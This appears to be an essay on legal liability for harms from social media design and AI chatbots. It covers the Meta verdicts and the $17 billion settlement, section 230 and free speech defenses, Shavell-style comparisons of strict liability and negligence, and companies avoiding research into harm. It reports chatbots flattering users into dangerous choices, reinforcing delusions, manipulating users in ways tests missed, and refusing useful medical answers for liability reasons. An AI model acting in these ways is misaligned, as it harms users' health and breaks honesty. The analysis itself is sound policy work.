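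Chatbot cases may divide in the same way. Adam Raine's parents allege that he had hundreds of chats a day, so they can argue that the product held his attention too well. Because the man on the blood thinner had only one conversation, his claim depends on what the chatbot told him.

Meta and Google have both appealed, as ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) reports. Kuhl scheduled three more bellwether trials, starting from October 28. The law professor Eric Goldman told the Daily Journal that he gives little weight to any of these outcomes until the appeals courts rule.

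### New Mexico v. Meta

New Mexico's case had two stages. In the first, the state accused Meta of violating New Mexico's consumer protection law, the Unfair Practices Act. On March 24, jurors found that Meta had made false or misleading statements and engaged in "unconscionable" practices that exploited children's inexperience, as The Durango Herald reports. They also found the violations willful.

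In New Mexico's case against Meta, the judge told the jurors to count people under 18 who had used the platforms because they were not properly informed of the risks, or who would have stayed away if they had been. According to KANW's *Santa Fe jury awards New Mexico $375M in Meta child exploitation case* (2026), the jury counted 37,500 users. With two kinds of violation per user, there were 75,000 violations, and the maximum penalty of $5,000 per violation brought the total to $375 million. The state did not have to prove that any of these users became ill. States suing OpenAI over its safety claims could ask for a similar count.

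The second stage, tried without a jury, concerned public nuisance. New Mexico's nuisance statute applies to anyone who knowingly creates, performs or maintains something that injures public health or safety, so it can cover behavior that a firm tolerated but did not design. Judge Bryan Biedscheid found that Meta had known that its platforms could be addictive. The evidence included testimony about internal research from 2018 that described features such as autoplay and endless scroll as "addictive-like".

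On August 6, Biedscheid ordered Meta to pay $567 million into a fund for prevention, screening and treatment. The state's expert had proposed a 15-year program, but he limited it to five years and reduced Meta's share because other platforms had contributed to the harm. The fund and the jury's penalties total $942 million. Meta said in March that it would appeal the jury's verdict.

Biedscheid relied heavily on an analysis by the health scientist Zachary Ward. Ward estimated that 21% of New Mexicans aged 11 to 17 with at least one mental health concern would not have had it without social media. A teenager in this group who sued individually would lose if this figure were the only evidence, but the state was suing over the total for the whole group.

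The estimate is open to dispute because unhappy teenagers may spend more time online, and Ward could adjust only for the other influences recorded in a state survey. Meta's experts testified that research had not definitively established that social media causes mental illness, but Biedscheid thought they had considered too little of the evidence. Nobody has produced a comparable estimate for sycophancy, so a state bringing the same claim against a chatbot company would have a weaker case on causation.

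Meta had argued that injuries to many individual users do not violate a right the public shares. Biedscheid compared Meta's platforms to a factory whose pollution spreads, because teachers, hospitals and police were dealing with the consequences. Florida could make Biedscheid's argument about ChatGPT, but it would need similar evidence from its own schools and hospitals.

### The $17 billion settlement

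The largest sum came from a settlement rather than a jury verdict. In 2023, 29 states sued Meta in federal court, alleging that it deliberately designed addictive features and hid the dangers. On August 26, 2026, about a week into a trial in Oakland, Meta agreed to pay $17 billion to resolve claims by 47 states, according to Associated Press' *Meta reaches $17 billion settlement with states in landmark trial* (2026). That is about one month of Meta's 2025 revenue.

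Meta also agreed to put a "hard cap" on children's daily use, stop push notifications during school hours and limit features such as "like" counts. Regulators might ask chatbot companies for similar measures, such as limiting a teenager's daily chatting or ending reminders to return, but no term in the agreement has an obvious equivalent for reducing sycophancy.

A settlement sets no precedent because it is an agreement between the two sides, not a court ruling. Evidence rules also generally prevent later plaintiffs from using a settlement to prove that a company was at fault. Meta may have settled because it expected to lose, or because even a small chance of an enormous penalty was too risky. It had told the court that penalties could theoretically reach $1.4 trillion, a figure legal experts considered unlikely or impossible.

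Jury verdicts do not bind other courts either. A lawyer suing OpenAI can cite Kuhl's or Biedscheid's reasoning, but another judge may reject it. Binding rules will have to come from appeals courts.

### How courts separate design from content

Meta and Google have two defenses that could end such cases before a jury considers whether they were careless. The first is section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. If a user posts a lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Meta. The second is the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to punish speech, including through damages in private lawsuits.

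Plaintiffs try to get around section 230 by arguing that they are suing over the company's own design. In the leading case, *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the parents of boys who died in a car crash alleged that a Snapchat filter displaying a user's speed encouraged reckless driving. A federal appeals court let the claim proceed because Snap's duty to design a reasonably safe product had nothing to do with publishing anyone's posts. In 2025, Nevada's Supreme Court applied similar reasoning to TikTok's allegedly addictive features.

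Sunil (2026) reports in *Google and Meta denied new trial in social media addiction lawsuit* that Kuhl told Kaley's jury not to consider content and later reasoned that the design features could cause harm whatever the posts contained. Infinite scroll can keep a child awake whether it shows cooking videos or diet tips. But its effect still depends partly on content, because an endless feed of boring videos would not keep the child awake.

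Biedscheid had the same difficulty when he chose remedies. He held that section 230 did not protect Meta because the state was challenging its design. But he declined to order changes to infinite scroll or autoplay, partly because those features directly affect how content appears, so an order might violate section 230 or the First Amendment. He also worried about handicapping Meta while its competitors kept the same features. His rulings suggest that a company may have to pay for the effects of a design even if a court hesitates to prohibit it.

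Other courts have favored the platforms. In 2025, a federal appeals court held that section 230 barred a suit blaming Facebook's algorithm for radicalizing the man who murdered nine people at a Charleston church. In July of that year, a New York appeals court voted 3–2 to dismiss similar claims over a mass shooting in Buffalo. The majority reasoned that section 230 protected the companies if recommendations were other people's content, and that the First Amendment protected them if recommendations were the companies' own expression.

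But the First Amendment may not protect every recommendation. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the US Supreme Court indicated that a platform expresses itself when it selects posts under its own content standards. The Court expressly left open whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to how users behave online. In August 2026, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California declined to block California's restrictions on "addictive" feeds (*Order Denying Motions for Preliminary Injunction*, 2026), though such an order does not finally decide whether a law is constitutional.

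### Would the same defenses protect a chatbot?

Section 230 is a much weaker defense for a company whose own model writes the words. The statute protects services from liability for information that another person provides, but a company loses that protection if it is even partly responsible for creating the information. When a chatbot quotes a web page, the company could reasonably argue that its model only recombines other people's text. That argument is weaker in the case of the man on the blood thinner, because the model wrote the praise for his idea of quitting his medicine.

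Free speech is a more serious defense. A chatbot's replies are words people choose to read, and a rule against certain replies would restrict what they can learn. In *Walters v. OpenAI* (2025), a radio host sued because ChatGPT falsely said he had been accused of embezzlement. A Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI, partly because the host was a public figure and could not prove "actual malice", a requirement the Supreme Court created to protect press criticism of officials. The judge applied a rule designed for human publishers to text written by a model.

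The best ruling for plaintiffs is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway held that the app could be a product. She also said she was not yet prepared to treat the chatbot's output as speech, because the company had not explained why words strung together by a language model should qualify. But she let the company invoke its users' right to receive speech, and the case settled before she could revisit whether the output was speech.

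The speech defense seems weakest when a company merely tolerated the behavior. Under *Moody*, a platform's protection comes from its own choices about what to convey. A company that trains a model to follow a written set of values can plausibly say the answers express those values. OpenAI has said that GPT-4o's sycophancy was unintended and contrary to its guidelines, so defending the flattery as its message would be awkward. It could still rely on users' right to receive the answers, and many users asked for GPT-4o back.

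Even if a chatbot's replies are speech, the Constitution does not protect all of them equally. In 2014, Minnesota's Supreme Court ruled in the case of a former nurse who had urged people he met online to kill themselves. The court struck down the state's ban on encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting suicide, including with words. If courts followed that approach in civil cases, the Raine family could more easily pursue its allegation that ChatGPT gave Adam practical instructions than its allegation that ChatGPT validated his thoughts.

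Biedscheid's judgment also covers chatbots. Meta said it was surprised that people were not using its chatbots as it intended, but Biedscheid thought it should have expected this. He ordered Meta to prevent New Mexicans under 18 from having romantic or sexualized interactions with its chatbots. The order directly restricts what a model may say, yet his three paragraphs on chatbots do not mention section 230 or free speech. It is a limited guide to how courts would treat flattery, because they accept restrictions on sexual material for children more readily than restrictions on ordinary conversation.

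The social media rulings support some complaints about chatbots more than others. The table shows whether a jury could judge each behavior without considering the content of the chatbot's words, which is the question behind Kuhl's instruction.

| Complaint about the chatbot | Closest social media equivalent | Must the jury consider the words? |
|---|---|---|
| It sends reminders that draw users back | Push notifications | Usually not |
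| It has no time limit for teenagers | Missing limits on use | No |
| The company trained it on thumbs-up ratings | Ranking posts by engagement | Not to judge the choice of training, but yes to show what it produced |
| It talks users out of leaving | Infinite scroll | Partly, because it prolongs the conversation with words |
| It agrees with false beliefs | A misleading post | Yes, because the jury must decide whether the user was wrong |

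Engagement-seeking therefore resembles the conduct in the social media precedents more than sycophancy does. Those precedents involve children, so they are less useful for claims about harm to adults, such as the claim by Stein-Erik Soelberg's estate that ChatGPT fed his delusions.

A plaintiff harmed by a chatbot's flattery can narrow the gap by challenging the reward signal. A court could order a company to stop training on thumbs-up ratings without dictating what the chatbot says, much as Meta could rank posts by something other than engagement. The man on the blood thinner could challenge the training this way, but he would still have to show the jury the chatbot's praise to prove that the training caused his stroke.

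## Which liability standard gives firms the right incentives?

Courts have held Meta liable for carelessness, misleading statements and a public nuisance, and AI companies could face any of these claims. Judges and legislators still have some freedom to choose which rules apply to chatbots. One sensible way to choose is to compare how each rule would change what a company does before anyone gets hurt.

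Economists usually start from the distinction in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) between a company's decision about how much care to take and its decision about how much of the risky activity to undertake. For a chatbot, care includes testing for flattery, and activity is how many people use the product and for how long.

### Care and activity

In Shavell's model, the best outcome for society is the one that maximizes

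W = b(y) − y × c(x) − y × l(x)

Here y is the amount of use, b(y) is its value to users, and x is the level of care. Providing one unit of use with that care costs c(x) and causes expected harm l(x). For any amount of use, the best level of care minimizes the sum of production cost and expected harm.

Suppose a company has three options, with costs in millions of dollars a year.

| Option | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total |
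|---|---|---|---|
| Don't test for flattery | 0 | 40 | 40 |
| Test and retrain | 10 | 15 | 25 |
| Test, retrain and have clinicians review sensitive conversations | 30 | 10 | 40 |

Under strict liability, the company pays the whole total, so it tests and retrains. It does the same under negligence if courts treat testing and retraining as reasonable care. Skipping them would save 10, but the company would owe 25 for the harm they would have prevented. Adding the clinicians would cost another 20 without reducing its liability, because it already owes nothing for the remaining harm.

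The company pays for the remaining harm of 15 under strict liability, while the injured people bear it under negligence. Suppose an advertising campaign would double use of the chatbot, adding 12 in profit after the cost of care and another 15 in harm. The company would run the campaign under negligence but not under strict liability, and running it would leave society 3 worse off if nobody else benefits. Only strict liability makes the company consider the harm when it decides how much to grow.

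This difference matters less if the people at risk are customers who understand the danger. Suppose a chatbot costs $8 a month to run carefully, is worth $12 to a user and causes that user $6 of expected harm. Under negligence the price is $8. A user who knows about the harm sees a true cost of $14 and declines, but a user who guesses the harm is $1 subscribes. Under strict liability the price rises to $14, and both decline, whatever they believe about the risk.

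Users probably underestimate the risk from flattery, since people in the experiments by Cheng and colleagues trusted the sycophantic chatbot more. This favors strict liability. But Shavell points out that even under strict liability, users need to know about dangers that money can't compensate for, such as death. And because many people use chatbots for free, a company might have to limit free use instead of raising a price.

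Users can also take precautions. Shavell proved that no liability rule can make both sides choose the right amount of activity, because that would require each side to bear the entire loss. The man on the blood thinner has a strong reason to avoid a stroke whoever pays for it, but the woman with the bakery might take bigger risks if an AI company had to cover her losses. Strict liability is therefore easier to defend for physical injuries than for failed businesses.

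### Precautions that courts can't see

A negligence standard encourages only those precautions that a court can check. *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities* (Shavell, 2018) gives the example of a construction firm that might keep using an old crane because nobody could easily prove that it needed a new one. Under strict liability, the firm would have to pay for every crane accident, so it would replace the crane whenever doing so was worth the cost.

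AI companies make many decisions that courts would find hard to judge. A jury can understand that a company failed to test for sycophancy, but it would struggle to say how much weight the company should have given thumbs-up ratings, or how many hours testers should have spent talking to the model. Courts may also set the standard of care too high or too low. Under strict liability, a company has a reason to get all of these decisions right, even those that no outsider will examine.

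Shavell argues that a court applying strict liability needs to know only how much harm occurred, but he sets causation aside. Causation is often the hardest issue in sycophancy cases, and courts would still have to decide it under strict liability.

Strict liability also adds less when reasonable care removes most of the danger. Sycophancy rates varied widely in the comparison by Bhattacharjee and colleagues, so much of the harm from sycophancy may depend on how much care firms take. Engagement-seeking differs because long use may itself be part of the danger. A company could test a companion chatbot thoroughly and still harm people by persuading them to use it for six hours a day.

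### When the company pays for only part of the harm

The comparison so far assumes that injured people sue and win whenever they should. Suppose a company can choose among three training settings, and its profit reflects all of the product's benefits. Amounts are again in millions of dollars.

| Training setting | Profit | Harm | Profit after paying for all the harm | Profit after paying for 30% of it |
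|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little flattery | 100 | 10 | 90 | 97 |
| Moderate flattery | 120 | 40 | 80 | 108 |
| Heavy flattery | 130 | 90 | 40 | 103 |

With no liability, the company chooses heavy flattery. If it must pay for all the harm, it chooses little flattery, which is also best for society. If courts make it pay for only 30% of the harm, it chooses moderate flattery. Little flattery becomes the most profitable choice only if courts make the company pay for more than two-thirds of the harm.

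One solution is to divide damages by 0.3, so that the company pays about $3.33 for each dollar of proven harm. Its expected payments then equal the full harm, and the company again chooses little flattery.

Negligence has the same weakness. Suppose courts treat a low level of flattery as reasonable care. A company that chose a moderate level would earn 20 more and cause 30 of extra harm, but it would pay for only 9 of that harm, so it would still gain 11.

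The share of harm that a company pays for also varies by injury. If victims have only statistical evidence, a company pays nothing when its AI's flattery multiplies a risk by 1.5, but can pay for one and a half times the harm it caused when the flattery triples the risk.

A single damages multiplier can't correct for this. Suppose a company pays for 60% of the harm from suicides and 1% of the harm from bad business advice. Multiplying both by 3.33 would make it pay for twice the harm from suicides and about 3% of the harm from business advice. The right multiplier for the business advice is 100, but a punitive award of 99 times the compensation would almost certainly be unconstitutional.

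Punitive damages are the closest thing to such a multiplier in American law, but courts award them based on how badly the defendant behaved, whereas the economic case for a multiplier depends on how often similar harm goes uncompensated. A company that tolerated mild flattery from its AI in good faith might deserve no punishment but still need a large multiplier to have the right incentives.

### Benefits that the company can't charge for

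In two other hypothetical cases, both companies have taken reasonable care, and the liability rule determines whether each one releases its product.

| | Medical chatbot | Companion chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Profit before liability | 5 | 20 |
| Remaining harm | 20 | 30 |
| Benefit to others | 50 | 0 |
| Net effect on society | +35 | −10 |
| Does the company release it under negligence? | Yes | Yes |
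| Does the company release it under strict liability? | No | No |

The benefit to others is value the company can't turn into revenue, such as earlier treatment for people who got good answers for free. Strict liability keeps a valuable medical chatbot off the market, while negligence allows a companion chatbot that does more harm than good.

Shavell would combine strict liability with a subsidy. If a blasting company causes $5,000 of harm and creates $1,000 of benefits for others on each job, it should pay for the harm and receive $1,000 from the government. A subsidy of 50 would leave the medical chatbot's maker with 35, so the maker would release the product.

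Ramakrishnan doubts that such subsidies would work for general-purpose AI, because a company also decides how its model answers each kind of question. Suppose under strict liability, a company would make $8 million from a model that refuses questions about safe dosages and $2 million from one that answers them well. If the company received a $50 million grant for medical AI whichever model it built, refusal would still be $6 million more profitable. The government would have to subsidize the good answers specifically, which would take a lot of expertise.

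Medical answers can benefit people other than the company that provides them, which is a strong reason not to make companies pay for every injury that follows one. This is a weak reason to excuse flattery, since praising a man for giving up his blood thinner helps nobody else. But to limit strict liability to flattery, a court would have to distinguish flattering answers from reasonable ones that turned out badly, which would bring back much of the inquiry into what the company should have done.

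### Weil's case for strict liability

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, is one of the main advocates of strict liability for advanced AI. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* (2024), Weil identifies two gaps in current law: injured people must prove negligence, and they can seldom get punitive damages. Weil would apply strict liability and make punitive damages much more widely available.

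The proposal is mainly about disasters. AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), a podcast interview, discusses letting people sue over "nearly catastrophic" events. No company could pay for a true catastrophe, and there might be nobody left to sue, so a near miss may be the only chance to make a company pay for the risk it took.

In *Your AI Breaks It?*, Weil compares developing frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and argues that training frontier models meets the requirement that the activity be uncommon, because it takes so much computing power. Shavell would drop the requirement, since an activity doesn't become safer when many people do it, and no other country appears to have the rule. Either way, Weil would still have to show that a serious danger remains after reasonable care.

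Weil's best argument against negligence concerns dangers that no available precaution would remove. In a July 2026 manuscript that Ramakrishnan discusses, Weil contends that a negligence case is about which precaution the company should have added. On that view, a company would not be liable for "emergent behaviors that current science cannot predict or prevent".

Ramakrishnan replies that releasing such a model can itself be careless. In 2014, for example, Pennsylvania's Supreme Court held that a drug company can be negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. This is a good answer for the companion chatbot, if a jury can tell that its harms exceed its benefits.

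Negligence works less well for decisions about how much to expand. Ramakrishnan accepts that few judges would let a jury hold a driver liable for taking a longer route because it was prettier. OpenAI's reported goal of 5% more daily users is more like the longer route than the dangerous drug. No single extra visit looks careless, even if the total harm exceeds the total benefit.

Ordinary sycophancy doesn't fit Weil's argument very well because companies can predict it and reduce it. The hidden manipulation in the simulations by Williams and colleagues fits better because standard tests missed it. If a company had used every available test and still released a model that manipulated 2% of its users, strict liability would probably help those users more than negligence would.

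### Ramakrishnan's case for negligence

Ramakrishnan's main objection to strict liability is that it would discourage useful answers. In one example, a user truthfully tells a chatbot that he is a lawyer researching AI liability. He discusses hypothetical cases about suicide with it and later uses what he learned to kill himself. Under a general rule of strict liability, the developer would have to pay, even though the conversation seemed legitimate. Companies might respond by refusing to discuss the subject, or by selling to businesses instead of consumers, some of whom have mental health problems.

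When an AI gives a shocking reply, Ramakrishnan's proposal to let a jury infer that the company was careless would give victims much of the benefit of strict liability. The company could still defend itself, so it would still have a reason to take precautions that a court could recognize.

Negligence cases also expose what managers did, and Ramakrishnan cites studies finding that damage to a company's reputation can deter it more than the money it loses in court. But reputation is a weaker deterrent when users like the behavior. In August 2025, for example, OpenAI brought back GPT-4o because users publicly complained about losing it.

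Mild flattery remains the hardest case for this approach. Reducing it may cost a company revenue, so a company that expects few claims will be tempted to tolerate it. Strict liability would not solve this either, because people who don't know that flattery cost them money won't sue under any rule.

### Would liability slow useful products?

Critics worry that even ordinary liability will go too far. *The Case for AI Liability* (Weil, 2025) responds to Kevin Frazier, who supported a federal moratorium on state AI laws. Frazier argued that differing state liability rules would stifle innovation and disadvantage smaller developers. He also thought it premature to rely on tort law while norms for AI were still developing.

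In response to the worry about innovation, Shavell argues that it is usually good for a product to disappear if its maker would have to pay for the harm it causes, since the harm was greater than the product's worth. The exception is a product with large benefits for people who don't buy it. Ramakrishnan gives vaccines as an example. A vaccine also protects people who never took it, so its maker can't charge for all the good it does. Liability probably drove some vaccines off the market, and protecting manufacturers from lawsuits helped revive production.

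A company can make a chatbot less flattering without withdrawing it, so the case is only loosely comparable to a vaccine that is missing from the market. The critics' argument is more convincing when reducing flattery also makes a model worse at medicine or coding, or when a startup can't afford lawyers to defend a careful product. Frazier's point about developing norms was stronger before researchers published good tests for sycophancy.

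Some critics accept part of the case for liability. *How Should AI Liability Work*, a newsletter essay, grants that advocates "have a point" when they hope liability will create a "race to the top" on safety. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes an alternative in which governments authorize private organizations to certify developers that meet a heightened standard of care. Joining would be voluntary, and certified developers would be protected from tort claims over users' misuse of their models.

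The effect of Ball's proposal on sycophancy cases would depend on what counts as misuse. If the protection covered conversations like Adam Raine's, which OpenAI has called misuse, certification could block many of the current suits. The protection should apply when someone uses a model to attack others, but not when a vulnerable person believes what the model tells him. The proposal would leave consumer protection law in place, so states could still sue over false safety claims.

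### Companies that can't pay

Ramakrishnan argues that strict liability works badly when a disaster would bankrupt the company, because a company can't lose more than it has. In Ramakrishnan's example, which involves three safety programs, the company has $5 billion and the disaster would cause $200 billion of damage.

| Safety program | Cost | Chance of disaster | Expected harm to society | Company's expected loss if liable |
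|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is best for society, but under strict liability the company chooses the basic program because it minimizes the company's own cost plus expected loss. That total is $60 million for the basic program, $75 million for the advanced one and $205 million for the comprehensive one.

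Under negligence, the company can avoid liability by meeting the court's standard. If that standard is the advanced program, the company complies, because complying costs $50 million, which is less than $60 million. A company that cares only about expected profit would not adopt the comprehensive program, because it would have to spend an extra $190 million to avoid an expected loss of $50 million. For such a company, the figures don't support Ramakrishnan's suggestion that negligence would also create a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive program. Only regulation or a much larger stake in the outcome would lead the company to adopt it.

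In sycophancy cases, insolvency matters most for small companies. A leading developer could pay several large judgments, but a startup with a popular companion app might have almost nothing left after one. Its founders could keep earlier profits and let the company fail when the claims arrived. Legislators could prevent some of this by requiring such companies to carry insurance.

### Insurance

Insurance can weaken a chatbot company's incentive to reduce sycophancy if every company pays the same premium, but it can strengthen that incentive if the premium rises with the model's sycophancy rate. An insurer could also charge by hours of use. Shavell notes that car insurance premiums often reflect the miles people drive, and that strict liability would raise the cost of each mile. An hourly premium would similarly make a companion app's maker consider how much use to encourage.

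Sycophancy should be easier to insure than many AI risks because an insurer can run the tests itself. Ramakrishnan points out that people can misuse general-purpose models in so many ways that the overall risk is hard to insure. But sycophancy claims may still arrive all at once. Unlike a car crash, which injures a few people, a bad update can reach hundreds of millions overnight, and companies that use similar training methods may make the same mistake.

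California doesn't allow companies to insure against punitive damages. An insured company there therefore still has a financial reason to avoid the worst conduct.

### Penalties and surrendered profits

Public enforcement works better when harm is spread thinly, because a state can act without waiting for each victim to notice an injury. In the example with three training settings, the company earns 20 more from moderate flattery than from low flattery. Any penalty above 20 would deter the company if it were certain to be caught, but the penalty would have to exceed about 67 if the chance of being caught were 30%.

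Actual penalties may be far from the right amount. Meta's penalty in New Mexico, for example, depended on the number of violations, which doesn't measure how badly anyone was hurt. Counting every user as a separate violation could make even a useful product unprofitable, while a firm might treat a small penalty for a single false statement as a business expense.

A court could instead make the company give up the profit it earned from the behavior. This is useful when the harm is hard to measure, because the company may have already measured its gain. A user trial like the one OpenAI ran for its HH update could help a court estimate how much flattery was worth to the company, though the court would have to separate the effect of flattery from the effects of the update's other changes.

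Surrendering profits is not enough of a deterrent by itself. If the company keeps the extra 20 when it isn't caught and loses only that 20 when it is, it still comes out ahead on average. The remedy could also discourage worthwhile updates, such as one that raises profit by 30 and harm by 10, so courts should take the profits only when the harm outweighs the benefits. The federal test for unfair practices already requires that comparison.

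Shavell also mentions combining negligence with a tax on the activity. A tax on each hour people spend with companion chatbots could discourage overuse without requiring anyone to prove an individual injury. But legislators would need to know how much harm an average hour causes, which nobody knows. A flat tax would also charge the same for an hour spent learning Spanish as for an hour that reinforces a delusion.

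### One rule or several?

Abraham and Sharkey argue in *Untangling AI Liability* that negligence, product liability, strict liability and special legislation should each govern some uses of AI or some types of harm. They also think the available insurance should influence how much liability is reasonable.

The best standard for sycophancy seems to depend on the harm and the product. When flattery contributes to a serious physical injury, a negligence rule that adopts Ramakrishnan's approach and lets courts infer carelessness from shocking replies would preserve useful medical answers, and victims wouldn't have to explain how the model was trained. For small financial losses spread over many users, making firms pay penalties and give up their profits is more promising than private suits. The case for strict liability is strongest for companion products that earn more the longer people use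 them and offer few benefits to anyone besides their users, though courts would still have to determine which injuries the product caused.

The drawback is that companies and courts would argue about categories. One chatbot can act as a doctor, a business adviser and a companion in the same conversation, so sorting cases by use could be difficult. Sorting by harm is easier after an injury, when everyone knows whether it was a stroke or a failed bakery. But a company chooses its training before any injury occurs, so it would have to plan for all of the rules at once. That may be tolerable for flattery, because the same tests and changes to training would reduce the company's exposure to liability under each rule.

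## Does liability discourage firms from looking for harm?

Tests that would help a company make its chatbot safer also create records that plaintiffs can use against it. If liability depends on what the company knew, its managers may prefer not to look for harm.

### When ignorance is cheaper

Suppose a company can spend $1 million to test a new chatbot for a harmful behavior. There is a 50% chance that the chatbot has it. Fixing it would cost $10 million, and leaving it unfixed would bring $30 million in liability. The table shows the company's average costs, in millions of dollars, under two rules about knowledge.

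| What the company does | Courts count only what it actually knew | Courts also count what a test would have shown |
|---|---|---|
| Doesn't test | 0 | 15 |
| Tests, and fixes the habit if it finds it | 6 | 6 |
| Tests, and leaves the habit in place | 16 | 16 |

If a company is liable only for harm it actually knew about, it saves money by not testing, and its users bear the harm. Testing and fixing becomes the company's cheapest choice when it is also liable for harm it should have known about, a standard called constructive knowledge.

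The second rule works only if injured users can prove what a test would have found, and some will fail to do so without the company's own results. If users recover only 30% of what they should, not testing costs the company 4.5 on average, compared with 6 if it tests. Testing becomes the less expensive choice once they recover more than 40%.

That may be achievable for sycophancy itself, because an outside expert can run published tests on the released model. But outsiders can't check whether signs of psychosis became more common among users after an update, because only the company has the conversations. Companies are therefore most tempted to avoid studying how the flattery affects people.

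### How Meta handled its own research

The fullest public record of a company managing damaging research concerns Meta, though much of it comes from the company's opponents and former employees.

In a 2020 study called Project Mercury, Meta and the survey firm Nielsen examined what happened when people stopped using Facebook. After a week, participants reported less depression, anxiety and loneliness. School districts suing Meta allege that it then called off further work and did not publish the findings, according to Carrier Management (2025). Meta has said it stopped the study because the method was flawed.

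*Statement of Cayce Savage* (2025) describes a more direct refusal to look for harm. Savage, who led research on young people's safety in Meta's virtual reality products, told a Senate subcommittee that a company lawyer decided what research was allowed. Savage also reported being told not to investigate harms to children, and so could not say how common they were. Senator Blackburn's office published a letter quoting similar guidance that barred researchers from asking teenagers questions that might lead them to discuss dieting or body image.

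Another former researcher, Sattizahn (2025), told senators that six current and former Meta researchers had provided sworn declarations and thousands of pages of documents. Meta called the hearing's central claims "nonsense", according to MyJoyOnline.

One of Savage's allegations closely matches the first rule in the table. The federal children's privacy law, COPPA, covers a general-audience service only if the company actually knows that a user is under 13. Savage says Meta avoided gathering data on underage users because it would have had to remove them and report lower user numbers to shareholders. ABC News' *Ex-Meta engineer says Instagram took 'don't ask, don't tell' approach on kids* (2026) reports that Arturo Béjar, a former engineering director, testified in August 2026 that Instagram's attitude toward children under 13 was "Don't ask, don't tell". The states in that trial accused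 Meta of violating COPPA, as CBS News' *Meta settles social media addiction suit with states for $17 billion* (2026) notes, but Meta settled before the jury could decide.

Judge Yvonne Williams of the Superior Court of the District of Columbia reviewed four of the internal documents in *District of Columbia v. Meta Platforms, Inc*. They date from November 2022 to July 2023, and federal litigation over teenagers' mental health had begun by October 2022. According to the documents, Meta's lawyers advised removing findings about teenagers' vulnerability because government investigators might use them, and blocking or redesigning research on mental health because of the lawsuits.

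In October 2025, Williams ordered Meta to hand over the documents. Attorney-client privilege normally protects legal advice, but not advice that a client seeks to commit a crime, fraud or similar misconduct. Williams found probable cause to believe that Meta had sought the advice to obscure its liability, but she did not decide whether Meta had committed misconduct. Meta replied that "no research findings were deleted or destroyed", according to Engadget's *Meta lawyers tried to block internal research showing teen harm, judge rules*.

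Federal judges have been more sympathetic to Meta. In January 2026, one declined to apply the same crime-fraud exception to some documents about Meta's research on young users (Field, *No Crime-Fraud Exception For Meta Docs In Discovery Row*, 2026). A magistrate judge later protected messages in which in-house lawyers had urged changes to a slide deck (Daily Journal, *Judge rejects bid to pierce Meta privilege claims in social media MDL*, 2026). The DC Court of Appeals, however, refused to set aside two orders requiring Meta to disclose such material (MLex, *DC Court of Appeals denies Meta petition to keep documents confidential*, 2026).

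Business groups had objected in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *U.S. Chamber Coalition Amicus Brief* (2026) that Williams's approach threatened routine advice on reducing the risk of lawsuits. The objection has some merit, because a lawyer may properly tell researchers not to exaggerate. But advice not to run a study can also be lawful, so rulings on privilege won't remove firms' incentive to remain ignorant.

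Fear of liability is also only one possible motive. It fits the documents Williams reviewed, but Project Mercury ended before the big lawsuits began, so concern about revenue or reputation may better explain the decision to end it. Savage dates the tighter control of research to 2021, when Frances Haugen, a Meta employee, leaked internal studies. That October, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, warned that criticism could discourage research. He wrote, "I'm worried about the incentives that are being set here," in *Mark Zuckerberg's full response re FB whistleblower testimony*.

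That warning was self-serving, but the New Mexico nuisance case partly supports it, because Meta's own 2018 research helped the state prove what the company knew. The state would have had less evidence against a company that had done no such research.

### Do juries punish companies for analyzing risk?

Juries may also think less of a company that has studied a danger. In *Corporate Risk Analysis*, Viscusi (2000) gave almost 500 jury-eligible people descriptions of car accidents. The descriptions differed in whether the company had compared the costs and benefits of a safety improvement before rejecting it.

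Participants were more likely to award punitive damages against companies that had made the comparison. Even a sound analysis did not protect a company. Awards tended to rise when the company placed a higher value on human life, as government agencies do, perhaps because participants used the company's figure as a starting point.

Viscusi was responding to a 1999 case in which a Los Angeles jury ordered General Motors to pay $4.8 billion in punitive damages over severe burns to passengers in a Chevrolet Malibu. The jury did so partly because the company had compared the costs of burn injuries with the costs of design changes. The trial judge later cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion.

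Viscusi's *Jurors, Judges, and the Mistreatment of Risk by the Courts* reports that jurors made more errors than state judges, and especially large ones about accidents that were very unlikely but very costly. A serious injury from a chatbot's flattery is that kind of accident for any individual user. Better instructions may not help jurors much. Viscusi's *Punitive Damages* describes a later experiment in which mock jurors could not or would not follow instructions designed to produce efficient awards.

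In *The costs and benefits of letting juries punish corporations*, the legal scholar MacCoun found the main result unsurprising given the outcry over Ford's Pinto. If that outcry explains the result, the popular version of the Pinto story, which is partly wrong, may still influence what companies dare to write down.

The companies in these experiments' accident scenarios had decided against the improvement, so the results don't show that jurors would punish a company for finding a problem and fixing it.

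A partial fix is more worrying because the company can still be punished for the harm that remains. Suppose the $10 million fix in the earlier example prevents only two-thirds of the harm, so the company must still pay $10 million in compensation. If a jury also relies on the company's test records to add more than $8 million in punitive damages, the company would have lost less money by not testing, even under the rule that counts what a test would have shown. Courts can avoid this by treating a good-faith test and repair as evidence against conscious disregard, as the California ruling on PG&E's tree program suggests they should.

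### Published AI safety findings in court

Plaintiffs have already used OpenAI's safety disclosures against it. Michael Lines used its explanation of GPT-4o's sycophancy, and Florida used its 2023 report. A company lawyer who read those complaints would have a reason to recommend shorter reports.

But disclosures can also help the company. In its answer to the lawsuit by Adam Raine's parents, quoted by Ramakrishnan, OpenAI says that GPT-4o passed "state-of-the-art testing regarding user mental health", and cites its published safety scorecard as proof. A company that had done no testing could not make that argument. The plaintiffs can still reply that the tests missed sycophancy.

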